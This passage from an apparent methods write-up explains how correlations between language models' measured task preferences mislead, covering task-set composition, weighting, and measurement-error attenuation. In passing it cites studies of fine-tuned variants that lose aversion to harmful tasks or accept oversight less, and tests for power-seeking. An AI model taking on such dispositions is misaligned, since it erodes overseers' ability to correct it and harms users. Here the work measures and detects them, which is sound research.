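The last column adds choice noise, assuming that utilities have a standard deviation of 1 and that the noise in each has variance σ² = ½. The gap between two random tasks then has a variance of 2 and the noise adds 1, so the correlation between the two models' momentary gaps is 2r/3 instead of r. Even two copies of the same model would give matching answers to only 73% of single questions. Someone who compared a few answers from each model could easily miss the difference between r = 0.9 and r = 1.

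Converting a correlation to the share of pairs ranked alike makes published values easier to judge. Mazeika and colleagues prompted a model to answer as various American politicians. The utilities of the simulated Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had a correlation of 0.98, while those of Sanders and Donald Trump had the lowest correlation of any two politicians, 0.13. If the utilities are roughly normal, Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez would rank 94% of pairs alike, and Sanders and Trump 54%. The simulated Sanders and Trump therefore have nearly unrelated utilities rather than opposite ones. The evil persona that Gilg and colleagues gave to Gemma also has utilities nearly unrelated to the default assistant's. Gilg and colleagues describe these utilities as anti-correlated, but the correlation is −0.146, which corresponds to ranking about 45% of pairs alike.

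Estimation error also counts as disagreement here. The two repeat runs on Gemma that correlated at 0.94 would rank about 11% of pairs differently, even though the model was unchanged.

The formula can be badly wrong if the utilities form separate clusters. In the earlier example, two models never pick a harmful task over a harmless one, their preferences within each group are unrelated, and r is 0.76 under a weak prior. The formula gives more than 75% agreement. But only 18% of pairs contain one harmful and one harmless task. The models agree on all of these and on half of the remaining 82%, so the true agreement is 59%. Both lists of utilities are available, so counting the pairs is better than relying on the formula.

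### Turning r into a distance

People often use 1 − r as a distance, since it is 0 for identical preferences and grows as they diverge. But it isn't a metric. A metric must be the same in both directions, be zero only between identical things, and satisfy the triangle inequality, which means that going directly from A to C is never longer than going through B.

Geometry shows where 1 − r fails as a distance. Each utility vector has one component per task, and r is the cosine of the angle between two vectors after centring. Suppose a researcher saves a copy of a model halfway through fine-tuning. The model's centred vector turns 45 degrees in the first half of training and another 45 degrees in the same direction in the second half.

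| Measure | Start to halfway | Halfway to end | Start to end |
|---|---|---|---|
| r | 0.707 | 0.707 | 0 |
| 1 − r | 0.293 | 0.293 | 1 |
| √(2(1 − r)) | 0.765 | 0.765 | 1.414 |
| Angle | 45° | 45° | 90° |

With 1 − r, the two halves of the journey add up to 0.586, but the whole journey is 1, which violates the triangle inequality. The other two measures satisfy it for any three models because both are lengths of shortest paths. If we scale every arrow to length 1, the squared straight-line distance between two tips is 1 + 1 − 2r, so √(2(1 − r)) is the straight-line distance. The angle is the length of the shortest path between the tips along the surface of the sphere.

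Both are pseudometrics on models, because two models whose utilities differ only in shift and scale have a distance of zero. The angle is also easy to interpret, because for jointly normal utilities, dividing it by 180 degrees gives the share of pairs that the models rank differently. That share satisfies the triangle inequality even when the utilities are not normal, because if models A and C order a pair differently, model B must disagree with at least one of them.

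The choice among these measures matters when adding up changes during training, or when mapping and clustering many models. It doesn't affect which of two variants is closer to the starting model, because all these measures put the variants in the same order. The angles also limit how far apart two variants can be, given each one's correlation with the starting model. If both correlate with it at 0.9, each is about 26 degrees away from it, so they are at most 52 degrees from each other and their correlation could be as low as 0.62.

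### Loss of scale

Suppose fine-tuning divides every utility by ten and leaves the choice noise unchanged. The correlation with the starting model is exactly 1, but the model's choices become much less consistent. With σ² = ½, two tasks whose utilities differed by 2 now differ by 0.2, and the model chooses the one with higher utility 57.9% of the time instead of 97.7%. A user would probably notice this long before a modest change in how the model ranks tasks.

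The simplest remedy is to report, beside r, either the spread of each model's utilities or each model's decisiveness. The spreads are comparable only if both fits use the same fixed σ. Nutter and colleagues collect 12,500 comparisons per model and fit all the utilities with σ = 1. To see how much decisiveness depends on the items, they draw 1,000 random resamples, use the same resample for every model each time, and refit. Because the models share each resample, the effect of an unusual draw partly cancels when they are compared. The same method would show how much a correlation depends on the items.

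Pairwise choices can't reveal a change that affects all tasks equally. If a variant's utility for every task fell by the same amount, the variant would make the same choices as before, and no measure calculated from those choices would detect the drop. Detecting it would require an option to decline both tasks, or some other fixed point of comparison.

### Finding the tasks that moved

A correlation of 0.9 can describe very different changes. If we standardise both lists to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and write n for the number of tasks:

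1 − r = Σ(xᵢ − yᵢ)² / (2n)

With 1,000 tasks and r = 0.9, the squared differences between two models' standardized utilities add up to 200. Every task might have moved by about 0.45 standard deviations, or 50 tasks might have moved by 2 and the rest not at all. The correlation is the same in both cases, but the second is more worrying if the 50 tasks are requests for help with fraud.

The formula also gives each task's contribution to the total, so a researcher can sort the tasks by squared difference to see which differ most between the models. Poorly measured tasks will also tend to rank high, since measurement error adds to the squared differences. The researcher can check for this by running the starting model again. If a task's utility moves as much between those two runs as it does after fine-tuning, its change isn't evidence that fine-tuning had an effect.

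### Other ways to compare two models' choices

#### Agreement on held-out pairs

The most direct alternative is to ask both models about the same pairs and count how often their majority choices match. This is easy to explain, and because it needs no Thurstonian fit, it is the better measure when the fit is poor or the preferences contain real cycles. Many close pairs will lower the agreement rate even for two identical models, so it needs a baseline from asking one model twice.

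Mazeika and colleagues used a measure of this kind when they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B to choose as a citizens' assembly would. A larger model simulated six citizens per question, with profiles from US census data, and the training target was the share of citizens who picked each outcome. On questions outside the training data, the fine-tuned model's agreement with the assembly's majority vote was 90.6%, up from 73.2% before fine-tuning. All the questions drew on the same pool of 373 outcomes, so this tests new pairs more than new outcomes. Agreement was a sensible measure because the aim was to match the assembly's votes on particular pairs, which a correlation with its utilities would have measured less directly.

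#### Difference in choice probability

Another option is the absolute difference between the two models' probabilities of picking the first task of a pair, averaged over many pairs. This distance reflects how strong the preferences are and doesn't depend on the unit of the utilities. In the tenfold example, if the starting model's utilities are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the average difference is 26 percentage points. It would be 39 points for two models with unrelated preferences whose utilities both have that distribution.

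As these figures show, the measure can't distinguish changes in decisiveness from changes in ranking. It is most useful for finding out how often a replacement model will behave differently, whatever the reason. Both models must answer at the same temperature, because a change of temperature alone would produce a difference.

#### Predicting one model's choices from the other's utilities

A researcher can also use the starting model's utilities to predict the variant's answers on new pairs, and compare the result with predictions from the variant's own utilities. Accuracy, like r, can't detect that all the utilities have shrunk by the same factor, because this doesn't change which task in a pair has the higher utility. Log loss, the usual score that penalises misplaced confidence, can detect it. It is the average of −ln p, where p is the predicted probability of the answer the variant chose.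 In the tenfold example, predicting 97.7% for a choice that happens 57.9% of the time gives an expected log loss of 1.60, compared with 0.68 for predicting the correct probability and 0.69 for predicting 50%.

This suggests predicting the variant's choices in three ways: with the starting model's utilities, with those utilities multiplied by the constant that best fits the variant's choices, and with the variant's own utilities. The improvement from the first prediction to the second measures the change in decisiveness, and the improvement from the second to the third measures the change in ranking and spacing. This is probably the most complete comparison described here, but it takes more work and gives a different result if the two models swap roles.

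#### Profiles by topic

Averaging the standardised utilities within each topic shows where a change happened. Gilg and colleagues sorted their 6,000 tasks into 14 topics, about 430 per topic on average. If each utility has an independent error of 0.32, the error of a topic average is only about 0.015, so these averages can reveal shifts far too small to see in any single task. They will miss a change that raises the utilities of some tasks in a topic and lowers those of others.

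Centring can also create apparent shifts. If fine-tuning raises the utilities of harmful tasks by 2 units and these tasks make up 10% of the task set, the overall average rises by 0.2. After centring, every other topic appears to have fallen by 0.2, although the model's choices among those topics haven't changed. Centring doesn't affect the gap between two topics.

### Distances that don't use utilities

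Several papers from 2026 compare models without asking for preferences. *Mapping and Measuring the Behavioral Evolution of Large Language Models* (Qiao, Ding and Fan, 2026) gave 32 models the same 10,000 prompts. It used an embedding model to convert each response into a vector, so that responses with similar meanings were close together. The distance between two models was the distance between their responses, averaged over all prompts. For 21 of the 32 models, the nearest neighbour came from the same family, such as GPT or Llama. This method works for any model whose text one can read, but it measures what models write, so a variant trained to be sarcastic could end up far from the original model while still preferring the same tasks.

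In *Agent Behavior Maps*, Fujikawa, Tamura and colleagues (2026) compared models that act as agents. They recorded sequences of actions in a simulated household and calculated the probability each model assigned to each action. They then subtracted each model's average log-probability, much as centring removes the average utility. This removed little useful information in their main test, where the average alone predicted success rates in the household tasks with a correlation of 0.20 and the centred values with a correlation of 0.88. They also compared how often the models used each type of action when actually running. These frequencies are closer to real behaviour than stated preferences are, but they also depend on what a model is able to do.

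Trait tests make it easier to name what changed between models. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, used another language model to score responses for 24 traits, including power-seeking and narcissism. They raised one trait at a time by prompting or fine-tuning and recorded how the others changed. Such tests can show that a variant has become more power-seeking, which no utility correlation can, but they only cover traits that someone thought to include. A utility correlation over a broad set of tasks can reveal changes outside those traits, including ones that nobody had a name for.

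Hunter and colleagues used Spearman correlations to compare changes from a baseline instead of final scores. This approach is also useful with utilities, since two variants of one model can correlate highly just because each still resembles the starting model. Correlating their changes shows whether training moved them in the same direction. However, if both changes are calculated from the same run of the starting model, they share its errors, and two variants that training left unchanged would show a correlation of about 0.5 between their changes. Subtracting a separate run of the starting model from each variant removes this effect.

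## How the task set determines the correlation

The correlation between two models' utilities can differ greatly from one set of tasks to another, even if neither model changes and every utility is estimated without error.

### A shared dislike of harmful tasks

Suppose two models each assign utilities to a set of harmless tasks and a set of harmful ones. Within each set, each model's utilities have a standard deviation of 1 and are unrelated to the other model's. Both models' average utility is 4 lower for the harmful tasks than for the harmless ones, and this is the only similarity between their utilities.

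Let p be the share of harmful tasks. The dislike lowers a task's utility by 4 if it is harmful and by 0 if it isn't, which creates a variance of 16p(1 − p). This part is the same in both models, so it is also their covariance. The unrelated variation adds 1 to each model's variance, so:

r = 16p(1 − p) / (1 + 16p(1 − p))

The correlation r is 0 without harmful tasks, 0.59 (1.44/2.44) when 10% of the tasks are harmful, 0.72 at 20%, and 0.80 at 50%. Each value is correct for its task set, but someone who sees 0.80 is unlikely to guess that the models' preferences about ordinary tasks are unrelated.

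A variant with the opposite profile keeps the starting model's preferences among harmless tasks and among harmful tasks but no longer avoids harm, so harmful and harmless tasks have the same average utility for it. Its correlation with the starting model is 1/√(1 + 16p(1 − p)).

| Share of harmful tasks | Variant that agrees only about avoiding harm | Variant that agrees about everything else |
|---|---|---|
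| 1% | 0.14 | 0.93 |
| 5% | 0.43 | 0.75 |
| 10% | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| 20% | 0.72 | 0.53 |
| 50% | 0.80 | 0.45 |

If ten of a thousand tasks are harmful, the utilities of a variant that has lost all its aversion to harm still correlate with the starting model's at 0.93. The share of harmful tasks also determines which variant seems closer to the starting model, and the order reverses when that share exceeds about 11%.

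Similar reversals happen with ordinary benchmarks. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) compares ways of assembling a benchmark that produce different mixes of subjects. A model's distribution of ranks differed significantly between two of these methods in 53.3% of the English comparisons and 54.4% of the Korean ones. Some changes in the mix also changed which model someone would select.

Some evidence suggests that real assistants agree more about harmful tasks than about others. In its 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported how four of its Claude models chose among 3,600 tasks. The lowest-ranked tasks were similar across all four, mostly requests for help with harassment, sabotage and hacking. The highest-ranked tasks varied slightly more. Claude Haiku 4.5 favoured debugging and mathematical proofs, while Mythos Preview favoured philosophical and futuristic creative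 projects. According to *Do LLMs have stable preferences*, Anthropic had earlier found that Claude Opus 4's strongest preference was also against harmful tasks. A task set with many harmful requests will therefore tend to make such assistants look alike.

### Large changes in small topics

The correlation can also stay high despite a large change in a topic with few tasks. Suppose a model's utilities for tenancy law questions start out average, and fine-tuning raises them by two standard deviations and changes nothing else. The typical tenancy question now ranks above about 98% of the other tasks. If tenancy questions make up a share p of the tasks, the correlation with the starting model is 1/√(1 + 4p(1 − p)). With 10 tenancy questions among 1,000 tasks, the correlation is 0.98, slightly higher than the 0.975 that Gilg and colleagues got after merely telling Gemma that it was a helpful assistant.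 With 100, the same change gives 0.86.

A real fine-tuning experiment shows how an overall score can hide a change of this kind, although it measured behaviour instead of utilities. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports the share of aligned answers on seven dimensions before and after a harmful fine-tune of Qwen3.5-9B. Across all seven, the share fell by 2.6 percentage points, with an interval from an 8.2-point fall to a 2.4-point rise, so the overall change was within the noise. But it fell by about 18 points on self-interest and about 16 points on acceptance of oversight, though the oversight result was borderline. The run had only 282 test items, so the results for single dimensions are rough.

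### Correlations within and between topics

A researcher can separate agreement about topics from agreement about the tasks inside them:

1. For each model, average the utilities within each topic.
2. Correlate the two lists of topic averages, weighting each topic by its number of tasks. This gives the between-topic correlation.
3. Subtract each topic's average from the utilities of its tasks, separately for each model, and correlate what remains. This gives the within-topic correlation.
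4. Calculate an ordinary correlation inside each topic that has enough tasks.

With b₁ and b₂ for the shares of the two models' variance that lie between topics, the overall correlation splits exactly:

r = √(b₁b₂) · r(between) + √((1 − b₁)(1 − b₂)) · r(within)

In the example with 10% harmful tasks, b is 0.59 in both models, the between-topic correlation is 1 and the within-topic correlation is 0. With two groups, the between-topic correlation can only be 1 or −1, and it is undefined if either model's two group means are equal. It is more informative with more topics, but still imprecise. If 14 equally weighted topics give a between-topic correlation of 0.80, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.47 to 0.93.

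Fitting utilities separately for each subject, as Zhou and Ackerman do, also prevents a shared ranking of subjects from inflating the agreement between models. However, separate fits can't show whether a model has come to prefer one subject to another.

#### How labels affect the result

The split depends on the topic labels. Gilg and colleagues had a language model propose topics from a sample of tasks, checked the labels in two audits of 300 tasks, and then had Claude Sonnet 4.5 classify all the tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini agreed on the main topic for 88.2% of the 2,822 tasks with labels that both classifiers used.

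When tasks are labelled with the wrong topic, agreement between topics can look like agreement within them. Of 1,000 tasks from the harmful-task example, 100 are harmful. If a classifier puts 12 of those 100 under harmless topics, the correlation among all the tasks with harmless labels is 0.17 instead of 0.

Correct task labels can still miss the property a model responds to. Anthropic noticed that recent Claude models ranked the construction of new languages highly, but complexity and novelty seem to explain this preference better than language does. Mythos Preview ranked constructing new kinds of music, mathematics or ecological systems just as highly, and a simple vocabulary list was much less appealing. So it helps to rate each task for properties such as harmfulness and difficulty as well. A researcher can then remove the part of each model's utilities that a property predicts and check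 how much of the correlation remains.

### Stating the topic weights

Every correlation implies a set of topic weights. If nobody chooses them, they are simply the shares of tasks that happened to end up in the set. To use other weights, a researcher divides each topic's intended share by its number of tasks, which gives a weight w for every task in that topic. The weighted correlation is:

r = Σwᵢ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √[ Σwᵢ(xᵢ − x̄)² · Σwᵢ(yᵢ − ȳ)² ]

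Here x̄ and ȳ are also weighted averages. Weighting lets researchers measure a rare topic well without letting it dominate the result. For example, they could use 500 harmful and 500 harmless tasks and give the harmful ones 10% of the total weight. In the harmful-task example, the correlation would then be 0.59 instead of 0.80, and researchers could still examine the 500 harmful tasks separately. Unequal weights reduce precision, so the 1,000 tasks would be worth about 610 equally weighted ones.

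Weighting each kind of task by how often people request it suits a question about everyday use. A question about misuse needs different weights, because these give little weight to rare but dangerous requests. If every topic gets the same weight, the correlation depends on how finely the tasks are divided into topics. The topics that Gilg and colleagues used include harmful requests, security and legal questions, and attempts to manipulate a model. Suppose two models have the same low utility for all three, and their utilities for the other topics are uncorrelated. The correlation between the models would be 0.51 if these tasks counted as one topic out of 14, and 0.73 if they counted as three.

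Weights can also come from the data. *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks* (2024) grouped benchmark prompts by which models succeeded or failed on them. It recalculated the scores using either only representatives of each group or weights based on distances between prompts. Some models moved by up to five places in the ranking. For utilities, one could group tasks whose utilities rise and fall together across several models. These should not include the models being compared, since their differences would then influence the weights.

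### Task sets with only pleasant tasks

If a task set contains only tasks that the models like, the correlation usually falls. Statisticians call this range restriction. A researcher can cause it by accident, for example by discarding every task that either model sometimes refuses.

Suppose two models' utilities are jointly normal and correlate at 0.90 over a broad task set. Someone then keeps only the tasks in the upper half of the starting model's list. The spread of the starting model's utilities shrinks to a fraction u of what it was, here 0.60, while the variant's utilities scatter around the straight-line relation as widely as before. The new correlation is:

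r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

This gives a correlation of 0.78 for the upper half. If only the top tenth remains, u is 0.41 and the correlation is 0.65. Selecting from both ends raises the correlation. With only the top and bottom tenths, u is 1.80 and the correlation is 0.97.

For one experiment, Zhou and Ackerman took options from the upper and lower thirds of each model's ranking. This made sense because they were testing whether a large difference in utility changes how a model behaves. But measuring the two models above only on tasks from the upper and lower thirds of the starting model's ranking would raise their correlation from 0.90 to 0.93.

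The formula does not correctly convert a correlation from one task set to another when the tasks form separate groups. In the example with 10% harmful tasks, removing them reduces the spread to 64% of its former value. The formula predicts that the correlation will fall from 0.59 to 0.42, but it falls to 0. Measuring the missing kinds of task is safer than correcting for their absence. A narrow range also makes the utilities less reliable, which lowers the measured correlation further.

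### Leaving out one source at a time

The table gives the full results of the refits in which Gilg and colleagues removed one source at a time from Gemma's task pool.

| Source removed | Tasks left out of 4,000 | Correlation with the original utilities |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 3,000 | 0.931 |
| MATH | 2,996 | 0.935 |
| WildChat | 3,001 | 0.945 |
| STRESS-TEST | 3,398 | 0.974 |
| BailBench | 3,600 | 0.990 |

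A model's utility for a given task therefore changes little even when the rest of the pool changes considerably. This is reassuring about the fit, but it doesn't show that the correlation between two models is equally stable. In the harmful-task example, removing the harmful tasks leaves every other utility unchanged, so each model's old and new utilities correlate at 1. But the correlation between the models falls from 0.59 to 0. BailBench, the collection of harmful requests, had the smallest effect on Gemma's utilities, but it could well have the largest effect on a comparison between Gemma and another model.

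Testing the comparison itself requires both models:

1. Remove one source's tasks from both utility vectors, and recalculate the correlation from the remaining utilities.
2. Delete every comparison that involved those tasks, refit both models, and calculate the correlation again.
3. Do this for each source, and publish all the results beside the correlation for the full set.

The first step isolates the effect of the mix, and the second adds any effect of changing the opponents. Repeating the test by topic also makes sense, because different sources can cover the same topics. STRESS-TEST contains prompts that push a model to help with ethically questionable requests, so a shared dislike of such requests could keep the correlation high even without BailBench.

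### Why 1,000 tasks carry less information than 1,000 separate observations

When a model's utility for one poem rises, its utilities for other poems will probably rise too. Gilg and colleagues measured Gemma's utilities for 500 tasks under 15 prompted personas and without a persona. Two patterns across the tasks accounted for 52% of the variance between these 16 sets of utilities. If the tasks had varied independently and by similar amounts, the top two patterns would have accounted for less than a fifth.

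This matters for the uncertainty of r. Suppose two unrelated models are measured on n tasks, with m tasks in each topic, and a share b of each model's variance lies between topics. The number of independent tasks that would give the same precision is approximately:

n / (1 + (m − 1)b²)

The share is squared because two tasks repeat information about r only to the extent that both models give them similar utilities. With 1,000 tasks in 14 topics and b = 0.5, the effective number of tasks is about 54. The standard error of r is 0.14 instead of the 0.03 expected from 1,000 independent tasks, so two unrelated models could easily have a correlation of 0.2 by chance.

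Using 10,000 tasks from the same 14 topics raises the effective number of tasks from 54 to only 56. Spreading the original 1,000 tasks over 100 topics raises it to about 308. Adding topics is therefore far more useful than adding tasks to existing topics for drawing conclusions about a wide range of work. The smaller standard error is appropriate if only the 14 topics in the set matter, but the result then can't be generalized to other topics.

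Very small task sets give imprecise correlations even without this problem. *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (Hung, 2026) compared eight models on 15 outcomes in four groups, including shutdown and repetitive work. Llama 3.1-70B and Hermes, which share the same base weights, had a correlation of 0.05. Even if the 15 outcomes were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.47 to 0.55. Hermes also gave usable answers to only 37.1% of the questions, which further weakens the comparison.

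#### Resampling by topic

Nutter and colleagues resampled individual items. To allow for similarity within topics, a researcher can draw whole topics instead:

1. From the list of topics, draw as many topics as it contains, with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Take every task from each drawn topic, counting a topic's tasks twice if the topic came up twice, and use the same tasks for both models.
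3. Calculate r.
4. Repeat this at least 1,000 times, and use the range of the middle 95% of results as an approximate interval.

The whole distribution, as well as the interval, can help show whether the correlation depends on a single topic. With 14 topics, any given topic is missing from about 35% of the draws. If a shared dislike of one harmful topic produced the whole correlation, about a third of the correlations would be close to 0 and the rest clearly higher. Intervals from so few topics are often too narrow, so they are best read together with the correlations found by leaving out each topic in turn.

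### Tasks that resemble the fine-tuning data

Utilities will often change most for tasks close to the training data, so the share of those tasks in the task set can determine how different a variant seems. Suppose fine-tuning raises one variant's utilities for mathematics tasks, and another's for poetry tasks, from average to two standard deviations above average, and changes nothing else. In a task set with 25% mathematics and 1% poetry, the mathematics variant correlates with the starting model at 0.76 and the poetry variant at 0.98. The two changes are equally strong, so the difference in correlation comes entirely from the task set. The example is plausible, since Gilg and colleagues measured real variants of Llama-3.1-8B with mathematical and poetic characters, and about a quarter of their main task pool is competition mathematics.

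Before measuring anything, a researcher can label each task as close to the training data or far from it, for instance by using an embedding model to compare the texts' meanings. The correlation across close tasks then shows how much preferences changed where training aimed to change them, while a separate correlation across distant tasks shows the side effects. When variants have different training data, the fairest comparison gives each variant's training subject the same total weight.

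Some variants bring up their training data in response to prompts on other subjects. Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* describes Qwen-14B variants trained on documents about an invented AI system. Of 18,584 completions, 15.2% mentioned that system or its invented developer. In a sample of 300 of these mentions, 41% had nothing to do with the prompt. These were free completions, so it isn't clear how often this would disturb a forced choice. Reading a sample of the variant's replies, especially those on tasks labelled as distant, would show whether it does.

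### Tasks the variant can no longer do

Fine-tuning can also remove an ability. A variant that can no longer finish proofs may stop choosing them when the template requires it to complete the chosen task. The utility of proofs then drops because the variant's choices have really changed, but the drop may not reflect what it would choose if it could still finish them.

A researcher can check this by measuring how well both models complete a sample of tasks from each topic. Another check is to ask the model to choose a task without asking it to carry out the choice. Anthropic included this wording among several it tried in its study of Mythos Preview. The task ratings from the different wordings correlated with one another at between 0.73 and 0.89, except for those from a question about which task was most helpful. Since wording alone can change the ratings this much, the researcher needs to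 ask both models both versions of the question.

The variant may also give no usable answer about some tasks. Researchers usually then compare the models only on tasks with utilities from both, as Gilg and colleagues did for their fine-tuned sadist and the default model on 1,207 shared tasks. This is harmless if the missing tasks are a random selection, but they often aren't. In Hung's study, five of the eight models had no missing scores, while Hermes lacked 30.4% and Claude 10.4%. The statistical method needed complete data, so the main analysis excluded Hermes, Claude and Llama.

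Leaving out tasks can hide the largest change in the data. Suppose 90% of the tasks have utilities from both models, and the correlation on these is 0.95. The variant never gives a usable answer about the other 10%, though the starting model's utilities for them are distributed like its utilities for the rest. If the variant's missing utilities were the same as the starting model's, the correlation for the full set would be about 0.96. If they were all three standard deviations below the variant's average for the other tasks, it would be about 0.65. Calculating both versions shows how much the conclusion depends on the missing tasks. Publishing the number of missing tasks by topic also helps.

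### Fixing the task set in advance

A researcher who has already seen the utilities can make two models look more or less alike just by adding or removing a topic, often with a plausible reason. Choosing the task set beforehand prevents this. A written plan can be short:

1. State which kinds of work the comparison should cover, and choose the sources, topics and weights to match.
2. Decide which tasks count as harmful or close to the training data.
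3. Set the rules for excluding tasks, including how many usable answers each task needs from each model.
4. Name one main correlation and the alternatives to publish beside it, such as the correlation without harmful tasks.
5. Save the plan and the full list of tasks with a date before either model answers a question.

Hung similarly recorded, before collecting data, that the main result would use all 15 outcomes and that a result for 11 of them would always appear beside it. With all 15 outcomes, 87.6% of the variation in preferences specific to individual models depended on the method of questioning, compared with 77.7% for the 11. He kept these rules in the study's own repository and did not register them with an outside body, so they are somewhat weaker evidence that the analysis followed the original plan.

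Researchers can't anticipate every problem when planning. If they find that half the tasks in a topic contain instructions that hijack the choice, they can reasonably remove those tasks, as long as they explain why and also publish the correlation with the tasks included.

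## How estimation error distorts the correlation

The examples of harmful tasks and tenancy questions used utilities with no error. In practice, utilities are estimated from a limited number of choices, and the errors usually make two models look less alike than they are. Errors that both models share can make them look more alike than they are.

### Why noise lowers a correlation

Write x for a task's estimated utility in the starting model and y for its estimated utility in the variant. Each is a true utility plus an error:

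x = x₀ + e

y = y₀ + f

Suppose the errors average zero and are unrelated to each other and to the true utilities. Then x and y have the same covariance as x₀ and y₀, but the errors increase the variance of both lists. Since r is the covariance divided by the square root of the product of the variances, it falls.

Reliability says by how much. It is the true share of the variance, so R₁ = Var(x₀)/Var(x) for the starting model, and R₂ is the same ratio for the variant. Substituting these into the formula for r gives:

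observed r = true r × √(R₁R₂)

Saccenti, Hendriks and Smilde (2020), in *Corruption of the Pearson correlation coefficient by measurement error*, trace this result to the psychologist Charles Spearman in 1904. The result also explains why a repeat run measures reliability. Two runs of one model have a true correlation of 1 and the same reliability R, so their observed correlation is √(R × R) = R.

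Suppose the starting model's reliability is 0.94, the figure from the repeat runs on Gemma, and a variant's is 0.60. If the two models have identical preferences, their estimated utilities will correlate at √(0.94 × 0.60), or 0.75. If the observed correlation is 0.70, the true correlation is about 0.70/0.75, or 0.93.

Adding tasks doesn't stop estimation error from lowering the correlation, because each new task's utility is also estimated with error. *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks may not localize correlations* (Rouder, Kumar and Haaf, 2023) makes this point about psychological tests in which each person answers many trials. The number of trials per person determines how far the correlation falls on average, and the number of people determines how much it varies by chance. Here, tasks correspond to people, and choices per task correspond to trials per person.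 With 10,000 tasks and a handful of choices about each, the estimated correlation would vary little by chance but would still be too low on average.

Recalculating a correlation from less data can reveal attenuation. *A measure of reliability convergence to select and optimize cognitive tasks* does this with psychological tests, recalculating correlations from random subsets 1,000 times at each of several levels of reliability. The average correlation is too low when reliability is low. The same check works for utilities. In the example with identical preferences, refitting each model's utilities to half of its choices would lower the correlation from 0.75 to about 0.62. If r is still rising steeply as more choices are included in the fit, it would probably rise further with more data.

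### When a noisy variant looks like a changed one

A reliability of 0.60 is realistic for a fine-tuned variant. By the earlier calculation for Qwen3-14B, 15 close comparisons per task would give a reliability of about 0.93 for the starting model and about 0.62 for the directly trained variant, which has weaker preferences. Their estimated utilities would correlate at 0.76 even if training had not changed the tasks' ranking or relative spacing.

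Refusals can lower reliability further, as they may have for the sadist that Gilg and colleagues fine-tuned. Their predictions from internal activity correlated with the measured utilities at 0.71 for the sadist and about 0.94 for the default assistant. Even perfect predictions of the true utilities would correlate with the measured ones at only √R, where R is the reliability. R should therefore be at least 0.71², or 0.50, for the sadist, whose reliability they didn't report, and at least 0.88 for the assistant. The sadist's reliability could be much higher than 0.50, because its preferences may have been harder to predict.

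Unequal reliability can reverse the order of two variants when they are ranked by their correlation with the starting model. Suppose the true correlation is 0.95 for variant P and 0.85 for variant Q. If P's reliability is 0.60 and Q's is 0.94, the observed correlations are 0.71 for P and 0.80 for Q. Using 1 − r to measure the size of the change would then wrongly suggest that training changed P more than Q.

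The most dependable remedy is to ask the noisier model more questions. Error variance falls in proportion to the number of choices, so if each additional comparison is as informative as the earlier ones, the variant with a reliability of 0.60 improves like this:

| Comparisons per task for the variant | Its reliability | Observed r if preferences are identical |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
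| 30 | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| 60 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| 160 | 0.94 | 0.94 |

### Correcting for attenuation

Spearman's correction divides the observed correlation by √(R₁R₂). It requires at least two independent runs of each model. With two runs of each, there are six pairwise correlations. The correlation between the starting model's two runs estimates R₁, and the correlation between the variant's two runs estimates R₂. The other four are each between a run of the starting model and a run of the variant. The corrected correlation is the average of these four divided by √(R₁R₂).

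All six must cover the same tasks, because a reliability from a broader task set would usually make the correction too small. Every run must also use the same fitting method and number of choices, because the reliability of a run with 15 comparisons per task doesn't apply to one with 60.

The correction works well only when reliability is high. Rouder and colleagues ran a simulation with settings typical of psychological tests of inhibition and a true correlation of 0.80. The observed correlations in such designs were less than half the true ones, and the corrected values ranged from 0.38 to 1.72, with about 10% above 1. Corrected values can exceed 1, the maximum for a true correlation, because dividing by a number below 1 magnifies chance errors as well as the correlation.

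The reliabilities are also estimates. Moss (2026), in *Inference for Disattenuated Correlations*, gives a standard error that allows for this. With s, s₁ and s₂ for the standard errors of r, R₁ and R₂:

SE² = [ s² + (r²/4)(s₁²/R₁² + s₂²/R₂²) ] / (R₁R₂)

For an observed r of 0.70 and reliabilities of 0.94 and 0.60, all estimated from 1,000 independent tasks, the corrected correlation is 0.93, with a 95% interval from 0.88 to 0.98. With 200 tasks, the interval runs from 0.82 to above 1, which is too wide to tell whether fine-tuning changed anything. These intervals are approximate because the formula assumes the three estimates are independent, but here they come from the same runs.

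Ignoring the uncertainty in the reliabilities can be a serious mistake. Moss simulated non-normal data with a true correlation of 0.9 and reliabilities of 0.6. Nominal 95% intervals that treated the reliabilities as exact contained the true value only 52% to 82% of the time, depending on the sample sizes. Moss's intervals, which account for the uncertainty, contained it 87% to 92% of the time, which is still too low.

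Moss recommends bootstrap intervals or latent-variable models when the raw data are available, as they are to anyone who has collected the choices. A latent-variable model would fit both language models' choices together and treat each task's two true utilities as a draw from a joint normal distribution. The correlation of that distribution is one of the parameters to estimate, and it can't exceed 1. Rouder and colleagues tested such models and found them better than Spearman's correction, but still imprecise. Their main benefit was a realistic measure of the uncertainty, but neither they nor any other method of analysis can fully make up for too few choices.

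### Errors that two models share

Spearman's formula fails if the same error enters both utility vectors. This happens when two models see the same task orders and have the same position bias, for example. Saccenti and colleagues derive what happens to the correlation. Suppose the true utilities have a variance of 1 in each model, each model's own errors have a variance of a, and an error common to both has a variance of c. Then:

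observed r = (true r + c) / (1 + a + c)

Shared error increases both the numerator and the denominator, so it can raise or lower r. With a = 0.1 and c = 0.2, two unrelated models have an observed correlation of 0.15, while two models with a true correlation of 0.90 have an observed correlation of 0.85. r is too high whenever the true correlation is below c/(a + c), the shared fraction of the error variance. Shared error therefore inflates r most for models that have little in common. For close variants of one starting model, noise will usually still lower r.

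Shared errors can also push the corrected correlation above 1, however many tasks there are. Suppose the two models have identical preferences and a and c are both 0.1. The researcher uses the same task orders for both models but draws new orders for the repeat runs. If only runs with matching orders are compared, the models correlate at 1.1/1.2, or 0.92. Each model's two runs correlate at only 1/1.2, or 0.83, because they don't share the error from the orders. The corrected correlation is therefore 1.10. If a corrected correlation is far above 1 with a large task set, shared errors are a likely cause, and capping it at 1 would hide the problem.

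### Shifts measured from one baseline

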